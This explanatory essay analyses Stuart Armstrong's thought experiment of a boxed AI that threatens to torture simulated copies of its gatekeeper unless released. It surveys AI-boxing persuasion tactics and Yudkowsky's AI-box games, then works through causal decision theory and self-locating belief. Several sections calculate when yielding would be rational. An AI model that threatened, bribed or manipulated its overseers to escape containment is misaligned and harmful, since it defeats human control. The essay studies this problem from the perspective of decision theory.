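# The boxed AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its gatekeeper: what causal, evidential and updateless decision theory recommend

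## The threat, its versions and what is at stake

The boxed-AI torture threat is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. An AI confined to an isolated computer tells its guard that it will create millions of conscious copies of him and torture those that refuse to release it. It then asks how he knows he is not one of the copies. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posed the problem in a 2010 forum post. It combines two puzzles that philosophers usually treat separately. The first, blackmail, is whether to give in to someone who will do harm if refused. The second, self-location, is what to believe about who you are when several people have exactly the same experiences.

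### The confined AI and its gatekeeper

AI boxing is a proposal for handling AI systems that might be dangerous. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, which hosts AI safety research, describes it as the attempt to isolate a powerful AI so that it can affect the world only through limited communication with a human liaison. The liaison is then the weak point, because the AI might persuade that person to release it. The page lists several ways it might do so, including offering enormous wealth, claiming that only it can prevent some catastrophe, and correctly predicting a disaster that it says it could have stopped. Among the "more speculative" ways, the page lists threatening to torture simulated copies of the liaison.

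Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the worry into a role-play in 2002. Some people held that a guard could always just say no, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI over private text chat while a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who decides whether the AI goes free. If the gatekeeper still refused to release the AI after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay him. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and persuaded both to let the AI out. By the Alignment Forum's count, he later ran three more games and Justin Corwin ran 26, and together they won many but not all of them.

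These results are weak evidence about how persuadable guards are. The players keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments worked or whether anyone tried threatening copies, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But the rules he wrote after the second game define the gatekeeper's role with some care. Only the gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI. He may resist by any means, including a flat refusal to be convinced, but he may not walk away or destroy the hardware before the time is up. The AI's player dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on it, so the gatekeeper cannot establish that the AI is honest.

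Armstrong kept the single guard and the text terminal. His gatekeeper, Dave, does not have to keep talking and can switch the machine off at any time.

### What the AI says to Dave

Dave has spoken to the AI once before, for three seconds, to ask about the weather. Twenty seconds into their second conversation, as he is about to leave, the AI makes three remarks in a last attempt to persuade him to release it.

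The AI first threatens to harm copies of Dave. If he does not let it out, it says, "I'll create several million perfect conscious copies of you inside me", and it will torture each one for a thousand subjective years. These are years as the copy experiences them, which a fast computer could simulate in far less time. This part of the threat does not endanger Dave himself, because the copies do not exist yet and only they would suffer if he refused. It can sway him only if he cares what happens to them. One commenter under the post replied "Don't care", which fully answers this part of the threat, whatever one thinks of someone who says it.

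The AI then says it will start each copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes earlier and replay his experiences since then, up to and including the threat. Because the copies' experiences match his, Dave cannot tell from anything he sees or remembers whether he is the original or a copy. The AI says it will torture only the copies that decide against releasing it, so each copy can avoid torture by saying yes.

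The AI ends by asking, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?" The question adds no new fact, but it shows that the threat can work even if Dave doesn't care about his copies. He only has to fear being tortured himself and accept that he may be a copy. If the AI makes the copies, they will all remember this conversation as Dave does, and they will outnumber the original by millions to one. How confident he should be that he is a copy requires a separate argument.

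Another commenter thought Dave could tell from the AI's wording that he is the original. The AI says it *will* create copies if he refuses, and it is still waiting for his answer, so no copies exist yet. But every copy, once made, would remember the same words and could make the same argument. If there were five million copies, the argument would be wrong for all of them and right only for the original.

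Armstrong also added a line asking readers to suppose that Dave knows, from the AI's design principles, that it is trustworthy. "Trustworthy" can only mean truthful about what it will do, since a machine that tortures millions of people to get its way is not trustworthy in any wider sense. The added line rules out the reply that the AI is bluffing and leaves only the question of what Dave should choose. Some commenters doubted that such an AI would be trustworthy, because a design that has failed badly enough to produce this threat is a poor guarantee of honesty. Whether the AI could or would do what it says is a separate question from what Dave should do if it can.

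### Four versions of the threat

People who discuss the problem often alter it without noticing, mostly by changing when the copies are created. Four versions are worth distinguishing.

| Version | When the AI makes the copies | Whom it tortures | Does the gatekeeper know he is the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage | Only after the real gatekeeper refuses | Every copy | Yes |
| Running-copies | Before it delivers the message | Each copy that refuses | No |
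| Copies-after-refusal | Only after the real gatekeeper refuses | Each copy that refuses | No |
| Torture-regardless | Only after the real gatekeeper refuses | Every simulated person, whatever the answer | No |

The hostage version is the AI's opening remark taken by itself. It is ordinary blackmail with unusual victims.

In the running-copies version, the copies are already at simulated terminals, reading the same text as Dave. Their number does not depend on anyone's answer. This version is the simplest to calculate with, so it is the default from here on.

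Armstrong's own wording gives the copies-after-refusal version, in which a copy exists only because the real gatekeeper has already refused. Anyone who is a copy therefore lives in a world where the AI is still confined. If the copying is perfect, down to the decision, every copy will also refuse and suffer for it. So a gatekeeper who says yes can conclude that he is the original and that no copies exist. He cannot conclude this in the running-copies version, because the copies exist whatever he says.

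A commenter proposed the torture-regardless version to make the threat nastier. The AI makes simulated people only after a refusal, puts them through a conversation like Dave's, and tortures them whether or not they agree to release it. These people need not resemble Dave closely (the commenter suggests Ewoks or smurfs), so the AI does not need a scan of his brain. Neither answer helps a simulated person, but a yes could still be welcome evidence. Simulated people exist only if the real gatekeeper refused, and someone who finds himself saying yes has some reason to hope that the real gatekeeper said yes too. The commenter designed the case so that this evidence would be the only reason to release the AI.

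A reply that works against one version of the threat may fail against another. "I don't care about copies" answers the hostage version but not the running-copies version. "My answer cannot affect whether I am tortured" is true for every simulated person in the torture-regardless version but false for every copy in the running-copies version.

### Two retellings

Many readers know the threat from later accounts that differ from Armstrong's. Scott Alexander calls the idea "simulation capture" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking essay on theology published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on April Fools' Day. In his version, the AI is already running a million copies of the listener when it threatens to torture them. The listener says he doesn't care about copies of himself. The AI answers that it started them five minutes ago and that all of them are hearing this message, then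 asks for the probability that he is the real one. Alexander expects all million and one listeners, including the real one, to want to comply.

His story is a running-copies version, but it leaves unclear whose refusal triggers the torture. The AI tells the real listener and the copies at the same time that if "you" don't let it out, it will torture the copies. If each copy's own refusal triggers that copy's torture, a copy has a selfish reason to say yes. If the real listener's refusal triggers the torture of all the copies, a copy's answer doesn't affect its fate, and the selfish reason for saying yes becomes much weaker. The running-copies version in the table uses the first reading.

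Alexander also offers a more metaphysical interpretation. Perhaps two copies of one consciousness are impossible, and a single stream of experience runs on a million and one machines. The AI could then pull 99.9999 per cent of the listener into its simulation by making the simulated runs slightly different. Readers of the essay objected that this gives consciousness a mystical power. The threat works without it, because Dave only needs to be unsure which of many separate people he is.

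Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a larger version of the threat, in which the AI claims to have made a trillion simulated beings, each with memories of a life and each deciding whether to open what it takes to be the AI's box. It says that those who open the box will live in euphoria indefinitely, and those who do not will be tormented forever. The beings are not copies of the listener, so they share only his predicament. Because the AI offers a bribe as well as a threat, a gatekeeper with a firm rule against giving in to threats would have to decide whether the rule also covers the bribe.

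### Putting numbers on the stakes

Three quantities are enough to compare the versions. N is the number of copies, T is the badness of one copy's torture, and R is the badness of the AI's real release, including anything it then does to people, simulated or not. Take N = 5,000,000, T = 1 and R = 1,000,000. The unit is one copy's thousand years of torture, so on these figures the release is as bad as a billion subjective years of torture, and torturing all the copies is five times as bad as the release.

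The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how bad it would be to release a hostile AI, and a gatekeeper who thinks it would end humanity might set R thousands of times higher. With these numbers, readers can check each verdict, and R falls between the harm of torturing one copy and the harm of torturing all of them, where the choice is hardest.

Whose suffering counts in the decision depends on the gatekeeper's values. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, showed that such values affect decisions in a related puzzle about Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake either once or twice, wiping her memory in between. He points out that it is not obvious the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three. Identical people can even want different things if their wishes contain the word "my": two nationalists who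 both believe "my country right or wrong" are at odds if they live in different countries. Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty, who cares about no other version of herself, makes different decisions from altruistic ones, who count everybody's wellbeing equally with their own.

Dave's case needs a similar distinction. A *personal gatekeeper* cares about his own torture and about the real world, but not about the torture of other copies. An *impartial gatekeeper* counts every copy's torture equally, including his own. The personal gatekeeper is less selfish than Armstrong's selfish Beauty, because he wants the real AI kept in its box even if he is a simulation.

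Decision theorists weigh uncertain outcomes by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the hostage version, let p be the gatekeeper's credence, or degree of belief, that the AI's claim about the copies is true. For an impartial gatekeeper with p = 0.1, refusing has an expected badness of 0.1 × 5,000,000 = 500,000, while releasing the AI has a badness of 1,000,000, so he should refuse. At p = 0.5, refusing has an expected badness of 2,500,000, so he should release it. The two options are equally bad when p × N × T = R, which is at p = 0.2.

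A personal gatekeeper in the same position compares a badness of 0 for refusing with 1,000,000 for releasing the AI, and refuses at any p. The AI's closing question changes the 0. If he may himself be a copy, refusing carries some chance of his own torture, which has a badness of 1. That is still only a millionth of R, and he would accept the torture if he were sure that the real release depended on him. The threat can influence him only because he doubts this.

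The same formula shows how sensitive the hostage version is to the story's details. With Alexander's million copies, the impartial gatekeeper breaks even only at p = 1, when he is certain that the threat is real. With Vice's trillion beings, and T still at 1, the break-even point falls to one in a million. If the torment is also eternal, no finite T describes it, and the expected torment seems to outweigh any finite R at any credence above zero. Armstrong's version avoids that problem because the torture lasts a thousand years.

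### Three theories of choice

Expected value alone does not settle what the gatekeeper should do, because theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he chooses the act that would be the best news, given what he would expect if he learned he had done it. Under updateless decision theory, he follows the policy that would have looked best before he observed his current situation.

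Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) in symbols. If A is the act and U the value of the outcome, EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average value of U in the cases where the agent does a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the value the outcome would have if an outside intervention set the act to a and changed nothing else except what the act causes.

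The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes it as follows. A Predictor examines a participant and then sets up two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the Predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expects him to take both. The participant chooses after the boxes are filled, knowing that the Predictor is usually right.

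Suppose the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. An evidential decision theorist treats his choice as evidence about whether the million is in the box. If he takes one box, the million is probably there, and he expects $900,000. If he takes both, it probably isn't, and he expects 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. He therefore takes one box, as he would with any Predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate. A causal decision theorist takes both, because his choice cannot change whether the million is there and the second box adds $1,000 either way. If he thinks the chance of the million is one half, for example, he expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both.

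Updateless reasoning also favours one box here, since a policy of taking one leads the Predictor to fill it. It differs from EDT when both boxes are transparent and the Predictor puts in the million only if it expects the participant, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind. A participant who sees the million learns nothing from his choice about whether it is there, so the evidential decision theorist joins the causal one and takes both boxes. The updateless participant leaves the $1,000, because before the examination the policy of leaving it was worth about $900,000 and the policy of taking it $101,000. *Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 paper on a closely related theory, applies this kind of thinking to blackmail. When its agent Fiona holds a blackmail letter and imagines refusing to pay, she pictures a world in which nobody blackmailed her.

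Neal's analysis of Newcomb's problem brings it closer to Dave's. He argues that a nearly perfect Predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view, where a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of. The participant then cannot tell whether he is real or simulated. Neal, who defends CDT, gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the participant is real, taking one box loses him $1,000. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the Predictor to put $1 million in the real box. The expected causal gain from taking one box is $499,500, so CDT now recommends it.

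The result depends on the simulated participant wanting the real one to get the money. If he is indifferent, only the case where he is real counts, and CDT goes back to recommending two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure that he isn't the real participant. The choice made by Neal's simulation determines what the real person receives, whereas in the running-copies version of Dave's case, a copy who says yes does not free the AI and saves only himself. Neal's even odds of being real do not carry over either, because he has one simulation for each real participant and Dave may have five million copies.

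## How confident the gatekeeper should be that he is a copy

If Dave believes the AI, he should be almost certain that he is a copy. For the running-copies version, the argument goes like this:

1. The AI is running N conscious copies of Dave.
2. No copy could tell its experiences and memories from Dave's.
3. Someone who knows that several people are in exactly his subjective state should give equal credence to being each of them.
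4. Dave and his copies make N + 1 such people, and only one is the original, so Dave's credence that he is a copy should be q = N/(N + 1).

With N = 5,000,000, q is 0.9999998, which leaves Dave one chance in 5,000,001 of being the original.

Dave's credence that he is a copy is a self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as a belief about one's own situation in the world, rather than about how the world is in itself. David Lewis illustrated the difference in 1979 with two gods, one of whom throws down manna and the other thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. Dave could likewise know how many copies exist and what each will answer, and still not know whether he is one of them.

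### Why divide credence equally?

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), defended equal division with a case much like Dave's. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base, and it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give probability 1/2 to being the duplicate, which is N/(N + 1) with N = 1, and that he ought to surrender.

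Elga's principle covers only people who live in the same possible world and whose situations feel the same from the inside. A commenter under Armstrong's post objected that if everyone were equally likely to be any creature, it would be a miracle that he was born a human and not one of the far more numerous ants. Elga's principle does not imply this, because the commenter can tell that he is not an ant.

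To argue for the equal split, Elga adds a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. Both men wake, each unsure which of them he is. The toss had no effect on the copying, so a man who learned that he was Al should still give heads 10 per cent. "Heads, and I am Al" is therefore one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". In a second version, the researchers let only one man wake: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10 per cent. "Heads, and I am Al" is therefore also one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities must then be equally likely. Since the coin has no bearing on who is who, each man in the first version should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as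 to be Al.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the case where only one man wakes assumes the conclusion. The man who wakes does learn something, namely that his identity matches the coin. If he was already 90 per cent confident of being Al, he should raise his credence in heads from 10 to 50 per cent. He should leave it at 10 per cent only if he already thought the two identities equally likely. Elga told them by email that the disputed step could stand as a premise with its own appeal. They don't find it appealing, but they still think an equal split is a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either identity.

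Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), doubts that the default should be a single number. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1/37, but Al merely lacks evidence about who he is, and Weatherson thinks that kind of ignorance doesn't justify a precise credence. Al could instead hold a range, say 0.2 to 0.8 for each identity, which still treats the two alike. Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), argues that no way of dividing credence among duplicates in one world is rationally compelling. No physical process assigns a person to the original's place or the duplicate's, so there is no objective chance for the credence to match. In practical matters such as betting, Adlam says, the credence just encodes the person's goals.

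These objections matter less to Dave than to Dr. Evil because there would be five million copies of Dave. Suppose Dave thinks himself a thousand times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. He should still be 99.98 per cent confident that he is a copy. To reach even odds, he would have to favour the original over each copy by five million to one, and nothing in his experience supports that. But if Azhar and colleagues are right, he could favour the original that strongly without contradicting himself, so the argument gives him a strong default but not a proof.

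Elga himself worried that, if credence depends on the number of copies, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and due to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains that it would torture for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he did not give up the principle.

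### Could Dave notice that he is the original?

Several of Armstrong's commenters looked for something in Dave's experience that no copy could share. The reply "there are no copies yet" fails because every copy could give it too. It looks better in the version where the AI makes the copies only after Dave refuses, because the original is then right that no copies exist while he listens to the threat.

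A case in Elga's paper shows why being right isn't enough. O'Leary, locked in the boot of a car, knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, the later waking has not happened yet, and he remembers no other. He still can't conclude that it is one o'clock, because he would remember exactly the same at two. Elga says that people should normally trust their memories, but not when they are confident that someone else, or they themselves at another time, has the same memories and is misled by them. O'Leary is certain that both wakings will happen, whereas Dave can't be certain that there will ever be copies, since that depends on a refusal.

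Other commenters doubted that the AI could copy a man it had known for 23 seconds through a text terminal. That is a good reason to doubt the AI's claim, but Dave still can't infer from the vividness of his own life that he is the original. A copy couldn't compare himself with the original, so if the AI guessed wrong about Dave's childhood, the copy would remember the wrong childhood as his own.

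Poor copying, however, weakens the case for equal division. Suppose the AI invents five million gatekeepers, each with a different life. Then either the life Dave remembers is the real gatekeeper's, or the AI made it up and the real gatekeeper remembers another. These are two possible worlds, and Elga's principle applies only within one world. Across worlds, Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to the idea that one's whole life is an illusion. To get back to N/(N + 1), Dave would have to assume that an invented life is as likely as a real one to feel like his. The same problem arises in the torture-regardless version, because its simulated people need not resemble him.

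There is also a philosophical objection, based on Timothy Williamson's view that whether an experience gives someone evidence depends on whether it gives him knowledge. On that view, the real Dave's evidence might include the fact that he has hands, though no simulation has hands. Weatherson mentions this objection but does not rely on it. It is little help to a gatekeeper, since a copy would be just as convinced that he had hands.

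### When Dave doubts the AI

So far Dave has taken the AI at its word. If his credence in its claim is only p, he is unsure both whether the copies exist and whether he is one of them, and philosophers disagree about how to combine these two kinds of uncertainty. Their usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday's waking. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

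*Halfing* keeps the credence of each world as it was and splits it among the observers there. Beauty knew she would wake, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She gives 1/4 each to "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday". *Thirding* also gives more weight to worlds with more observers in her situation. Beauty wakes twice on tails and once on heads, so she gives 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings, and hence 1/3 to heads.

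Let p be the credence Dave would give the AI's claim before considering that he might be a copy, based only on what he knows about the machine. If the claim is true, N + 1 people are hearing the threat, and otherwise only one is.

A halfer leaves the credence of the true-claim world at p and cuts it into N + 1 equal shares. The copies hold N of these, so

q = pN/(N + 1).

A thirder gives every person the full credence of the world he is in. Each of the N + 1 people in the true-claim world gets a weight of p, and the lone Dave in the other world gets 1 − p. The weights add up to p(N + 1) + (1 − p) = 1 + pN, of which the copies hold pN, so

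q = pN/(1 + pN).

Both formulas give N/(N + 1) when p = 1. With one possible copy and p = 1/2, they give 1/4 and 1/3 respectively. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, obtain the same two figures for a participant in Newcomb's problem whose Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate him. With N = 5,000,000, the two formulas can give very different probabilities.

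| Credence p in the AI's claim | q under halfing | q under thirding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999998 | 0.9999998 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999998 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.83 |

A halfer is never more confident that he is a copy than that the AI is telling the truth. A thirder thinks he is probably a copy as soon as p exceeds one in five million. If he starts with p = 0.1, allowing for the possibility that he is a copy makes him 99.9998 per cent sure that the AI is telling the truth, although he has learned nothing new about it. The initial value of p therefore matters far more to a halfer, unless the thirder can justify a tiny value.

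### Halfing or thirding?

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) gives the best-known argument for thirding. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she should give those two wakings equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after she has gone back to sleep. She should therefore give "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" equal credence too, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Elga admits that it is odd for a rational person's credence in heads to move from 1/2 to 1/3 without new information. His explanation is that Beauty's position in time had no bearing on the coin when she fell asleep but does when she wakes.

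*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published positions are thirder, and adds a similar argument for that view. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers either wake her or leave her asleep. While she dreams, the day and the coin are independent, so she gives 1/4 to each combination. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves three equally likely possibilities. A halfer can object that the dreams change the puzzle, though the original puzzle doesn't rule them out.

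Halfers also disagree among themselves about how to extend their answer to other cases, as Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. The dispute doesn't affect the halfing formula for q, but it does affect what Dave should think if he later finds out who he is. Suppose p was 0.1 and he learns that he is the original. A thirder's credence in the AI's claim falls back to 0.1. Double halfers started at 0.1 and stay there. Lewisian halfers, who follow David Lewis in updating on such news in the ordinary way, drop to about one in 45 million, because Dave was so unlikely to be the original if the copies existed. In Beauty's case, the same rule raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, which many philosophers find implausible.

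These puzzles favour thirding, but not decisively. A gatekeeper who doubts the AI will get very different values of q depending on which rule he accepts.

### When the copies depend on his answer

Dave can work out q without considering what he will do in the running-copies version, but not in the copies-after-refusal version, where copies exist only if the AI's claim is true and the real gatekeeper refuses. Cooper and colleagues' definition of thirding allows for this by making an agent's credence in being in a given situation proportional to how often he expects that situation to arise, given his own policy.

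Let x be the probability that the real gatekeeper refuses. Dave has to estimate x from what he expects to do himself, since the copies and the original think alike. His credence that the copies exist is now px, and the formulas become q = pxN/(N + 1) for a halfer and q = pxN/(1 + pxN) for a thirder.

Armstrong stipulates that the AI is truthful, so p = 1. If Dave is certain that he would refuse, x = 1 and both rules give 0.9999998. If he is certain that he would release the AI, x = 0 and he can be sure that he is the original. Between these extremes, the rules differ again. If his chance of refusing is 1 per cent, a halfer's q is 0.01 and a thirder's is 0.99998. Dave's confidence that he is a copy therefore depends on the decision it is supposed to inform, which makes his choice unstable if he fears torture enough to release the AI whenever he thinks he is a copy.

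## What causal decision theory recommends

In the running-copies version, CDT advises Dave to release the AI, whether he is self-interested or impartial. On the standard numbers he is almost certainly a copy, and a copy that says yes avoids a thousand years of torture without releasing an AI. In the copies-after-refusal version, CDT gives no settled advice, because once Dave is sure he will make either choice, the other looks better.

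### The formula

CDT weighs each outcome by how likely it would be if the agent took a given action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He suggested using the probability of a conditional, such as "if I took one box, the million would be there". EDT instead uses the probability that the million is there, given that the agent takes one box.

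The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two prisoners who think exactly alike, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. A prisoner who cooperates has good evidence that his twin will cooperate too. But he has no influence on his twin, so the probability that the twin would cooperate if he himself cooperated is the same as the probability that the twin cooperates. In the encyclopedia's words, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious". Each prisoner does better by not cooperating, whatever his twin does, so CDT recommends that neither cooperate.

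Lewis's own version of the theory, from 1981, is the easiest to apply to Dave. It relies on *dependency hypotheses*, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what he does now. The expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A),

where P(K) is the agent's credence in the dependency hypothesis K, u(K and A) is the value of doing A if K is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The agent uses his credences as they stand when he is deciding.

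If Dave believes the AI in the running-copies version, he has credence q that he is a copy and 1 − q that he is the original. If he is a copy, refusing causes the AI to torture him, and saying yes changes nothing in the real world. If he is the original, saying yes frees the AI, and refusing does no harm, because each copy's fate depends on its own answer.

### Why Dave says yes to running copies

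For a personal gatekeeper, the stakes are as follows.

| | Badness if he is a copy | Badness if he is the original | Expected badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | T = 1 | 0 | qT = 0.9999998 |
| Release | 0 | R = 1,000,000 | (1 − q)R = 0.19999996 |

He should release the AI when qT is greater than (1 − q)R. If he divides his credence equally, q is N/(N + 1) and 1 − q is 1/(N + 1). Multiplying both sides by N + 1 then leaves a simple condition:

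NT > R.

With the standard numbers, NT (5,000,000) exceeds R (1,000,000), so the gatekeeper releases the AI. He loses about 1 by refusing and about 0.2 by releasing it, and the difference of 0.8 is equivalent to 800 subjective years of torture.

The condition determines how many copies the AI needs. With Scott Alexander's one million copies, the two options are equally bad. With a single copy, as in Adam Elga's story of Dr. Evil, Dave's expected loss is 0.5 if he refuses and 500,000 if he releases the AI, so he should refuse. But Elga's Dr. Evil ought to surrender to the same kind of threat, because he minds torture more than abandoning his plan to destroy the Earth.

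The verdict also depends heavily on equal division. Suppose Dave thinks himself w times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. The odds that he is a copy are then N/w to 1, and he should release the AI only if NT/w is greater than R. On the standard numbers, that means w must be below 5. If w is 1,000, Dave is still 99.98 per cent sure that he is a copy, but his expected loss is about 1 if he refuses and about 200 if he releases the AI, so he should refuse. He should release it only if the odds that he is a copy exceed R/T, which is a million to one.

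An impartial gatekeeper also counts the torture of the other copies, but this doesn't change his decision. Suppose he expects three million of the others to refuse. Their torture adds 3,000,000 to the badness of both refusing and releasing, because his answer has no effect on theirs. He compares about 3,000,001 for refusing with 3,000,000.2 for releasing, and the difference is again 0.8. His threshold is therefore also NT > R. He may well believe that the others will answer as he does, but CDT gives this correlation no weight in his choice, just as it gives none to the prisoner's correlation with his twin.

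Each of the 5,000,001 people in Dave's position gains only 0.8 by saying yes, but together they gain 4,000,000, which is the difference between five million tortures and one release. Neal makes the same kind of check on his simulated version of Newcomb's problem, where the real and simulated participants each gain $499,500, adding up to the full $999,000.

For an impartial gatekeeper, then, following CDT produces the better total. A personal gatekeeper has more to regret, because if he and all his copies say yes, the original has released an AI he wanted to keep confined, to avoid torture he was never going to suffer. He could not have known this when he chose, but the outcome makes many people suspicious of CDT here. One of Armstrong's commenters complained that causal decision theorists are easy to exploit. Defenders of CDT face a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where people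 who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can reply that it would have been rational to cultivate a different disposition beforehand, but that the act itself is still right in the circumstances.

In the hostage version, Dave knows that he is the original, so this reasoning about identity is unnecessary. CDT gives the same recommendation as the simple expected values worked out earlier. The threat affects only the impartial gatekeeper's decision, and he should release the AI if his credence in the threat is above 0.2.

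### Does it matter that a copy has no power?

One of Armstrong's commenters thought there was no dilemma. If Dave is inside the box, he can't let the AI out, so his decision means nothing. If he is outside, the AI can't torture him. The commenter concluded that Dave should refuse either way.

The commenter is arguing from dominance. One act dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the facts are, and better in some cases. Taking both boxes dominates taking one in the standard Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist can ignore how likely the million is. Refusing would dominate releasing if a copy's answer made no difference, but it makes a difference to the copy. If Dave is the original, refusing is better by 1,000,000, and if he is a copy, refusing is worse by 1. Neither act dominates, so he has to consider how likely each case is.

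The commenter is right that a copy can't release the AI, but this makes yielding more attractive to Dave, because saying yes does no harm if he is a copy. If any copy could open the real box by saying yes, yielding would lead to the full loss R whether Dave was the original or a copy, and he should refuse.

Another commenter said that the problem comes down to whether Dave is willing to suffer torture to save the world. A personal gatekeeper is willing, since he ranks the release a million times worse than his own torture. But a copy who refuses is tortured and saves nobody, and Dave's refusal has one chance in 5,000,001 of keeping the real AI confined.

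The argument from powerlessness works in the torture-regardless version, at least for a personal gatekeeper. Refusing dominates, because a simulated Dave can't save himself whatever he answers, and the original avoids a disaster by refusing. An impartial gatekeeper can also ignore the case where he is simulated, since his answer would change nothing. But if he is the original, his refusal causes the AI to create and torture five million people. He is then in the same position as in the hostage version, and on the standard numbers he should release the AI.

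### When a refusal creates the copies

In the copies-after-refusal version, Dave's credence that he is a copy depends on x, his estimate of the chance that the real gatekeeper refuses. The following calculation is not from the literature. It combines CDT's formula with the values of q that thirding and halfing give, and it assumes that Dave is a personal gatekeeper who believes the AI.

If Dave is sure that he will refuse, he is almost certainly a copy. He then loses about 1 by refusing and about 0.2 by releasing the AI, so he should release it. If he is sure that he will release it, he must be the original. He then loses nothing by refusing and 1,000,000 by releasing it, so he should refuse. The table gives the cases in between for a thirder.

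| Chance that he refuses (x) | Cost of refusing | Cost of releasing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Release |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Release |

Decision theorists have known of this kind of instability since Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the story of Death in Damascus in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he knows that Death is very good at predicting where people will be. He should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* uses the story as its model of the problem, and notes that the story first appeared in the same paper as CDT.

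One way to deal with such cases is to look for a *ratifiable* choice, one that still looks best to somebody who expects to make it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the concept to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. In the running-copies version, releasing the AI is ratifiable because the number of copies is the same whatever Dave expects to do. In the copies-after-refusal version, neither a firm yes nor a firm no is ratifiable.

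A mixture of the two can be, if Dave is able to leave his answer to chance. He needs a value of x at which refusing and releasing cost the same. For a thirder, the odds that he is a copy are xN to 1, so the costs balance when xNT = R, or

x = R/(NT) = 0.2.

For a halfer, q is xN/(N + 1), and the balance point is

x = R(N + 1)/(N(R + T)), or about 0.9999992.

Both are stable. If Dave became more inclined to refuse, he would think himself more likely to be a copy and would move back towards releasing. If he became less inclined, he would move back towards refusing. At the balance point, he has no causal reason to prefer either answer, but leaning either way would give him a reason to move back.

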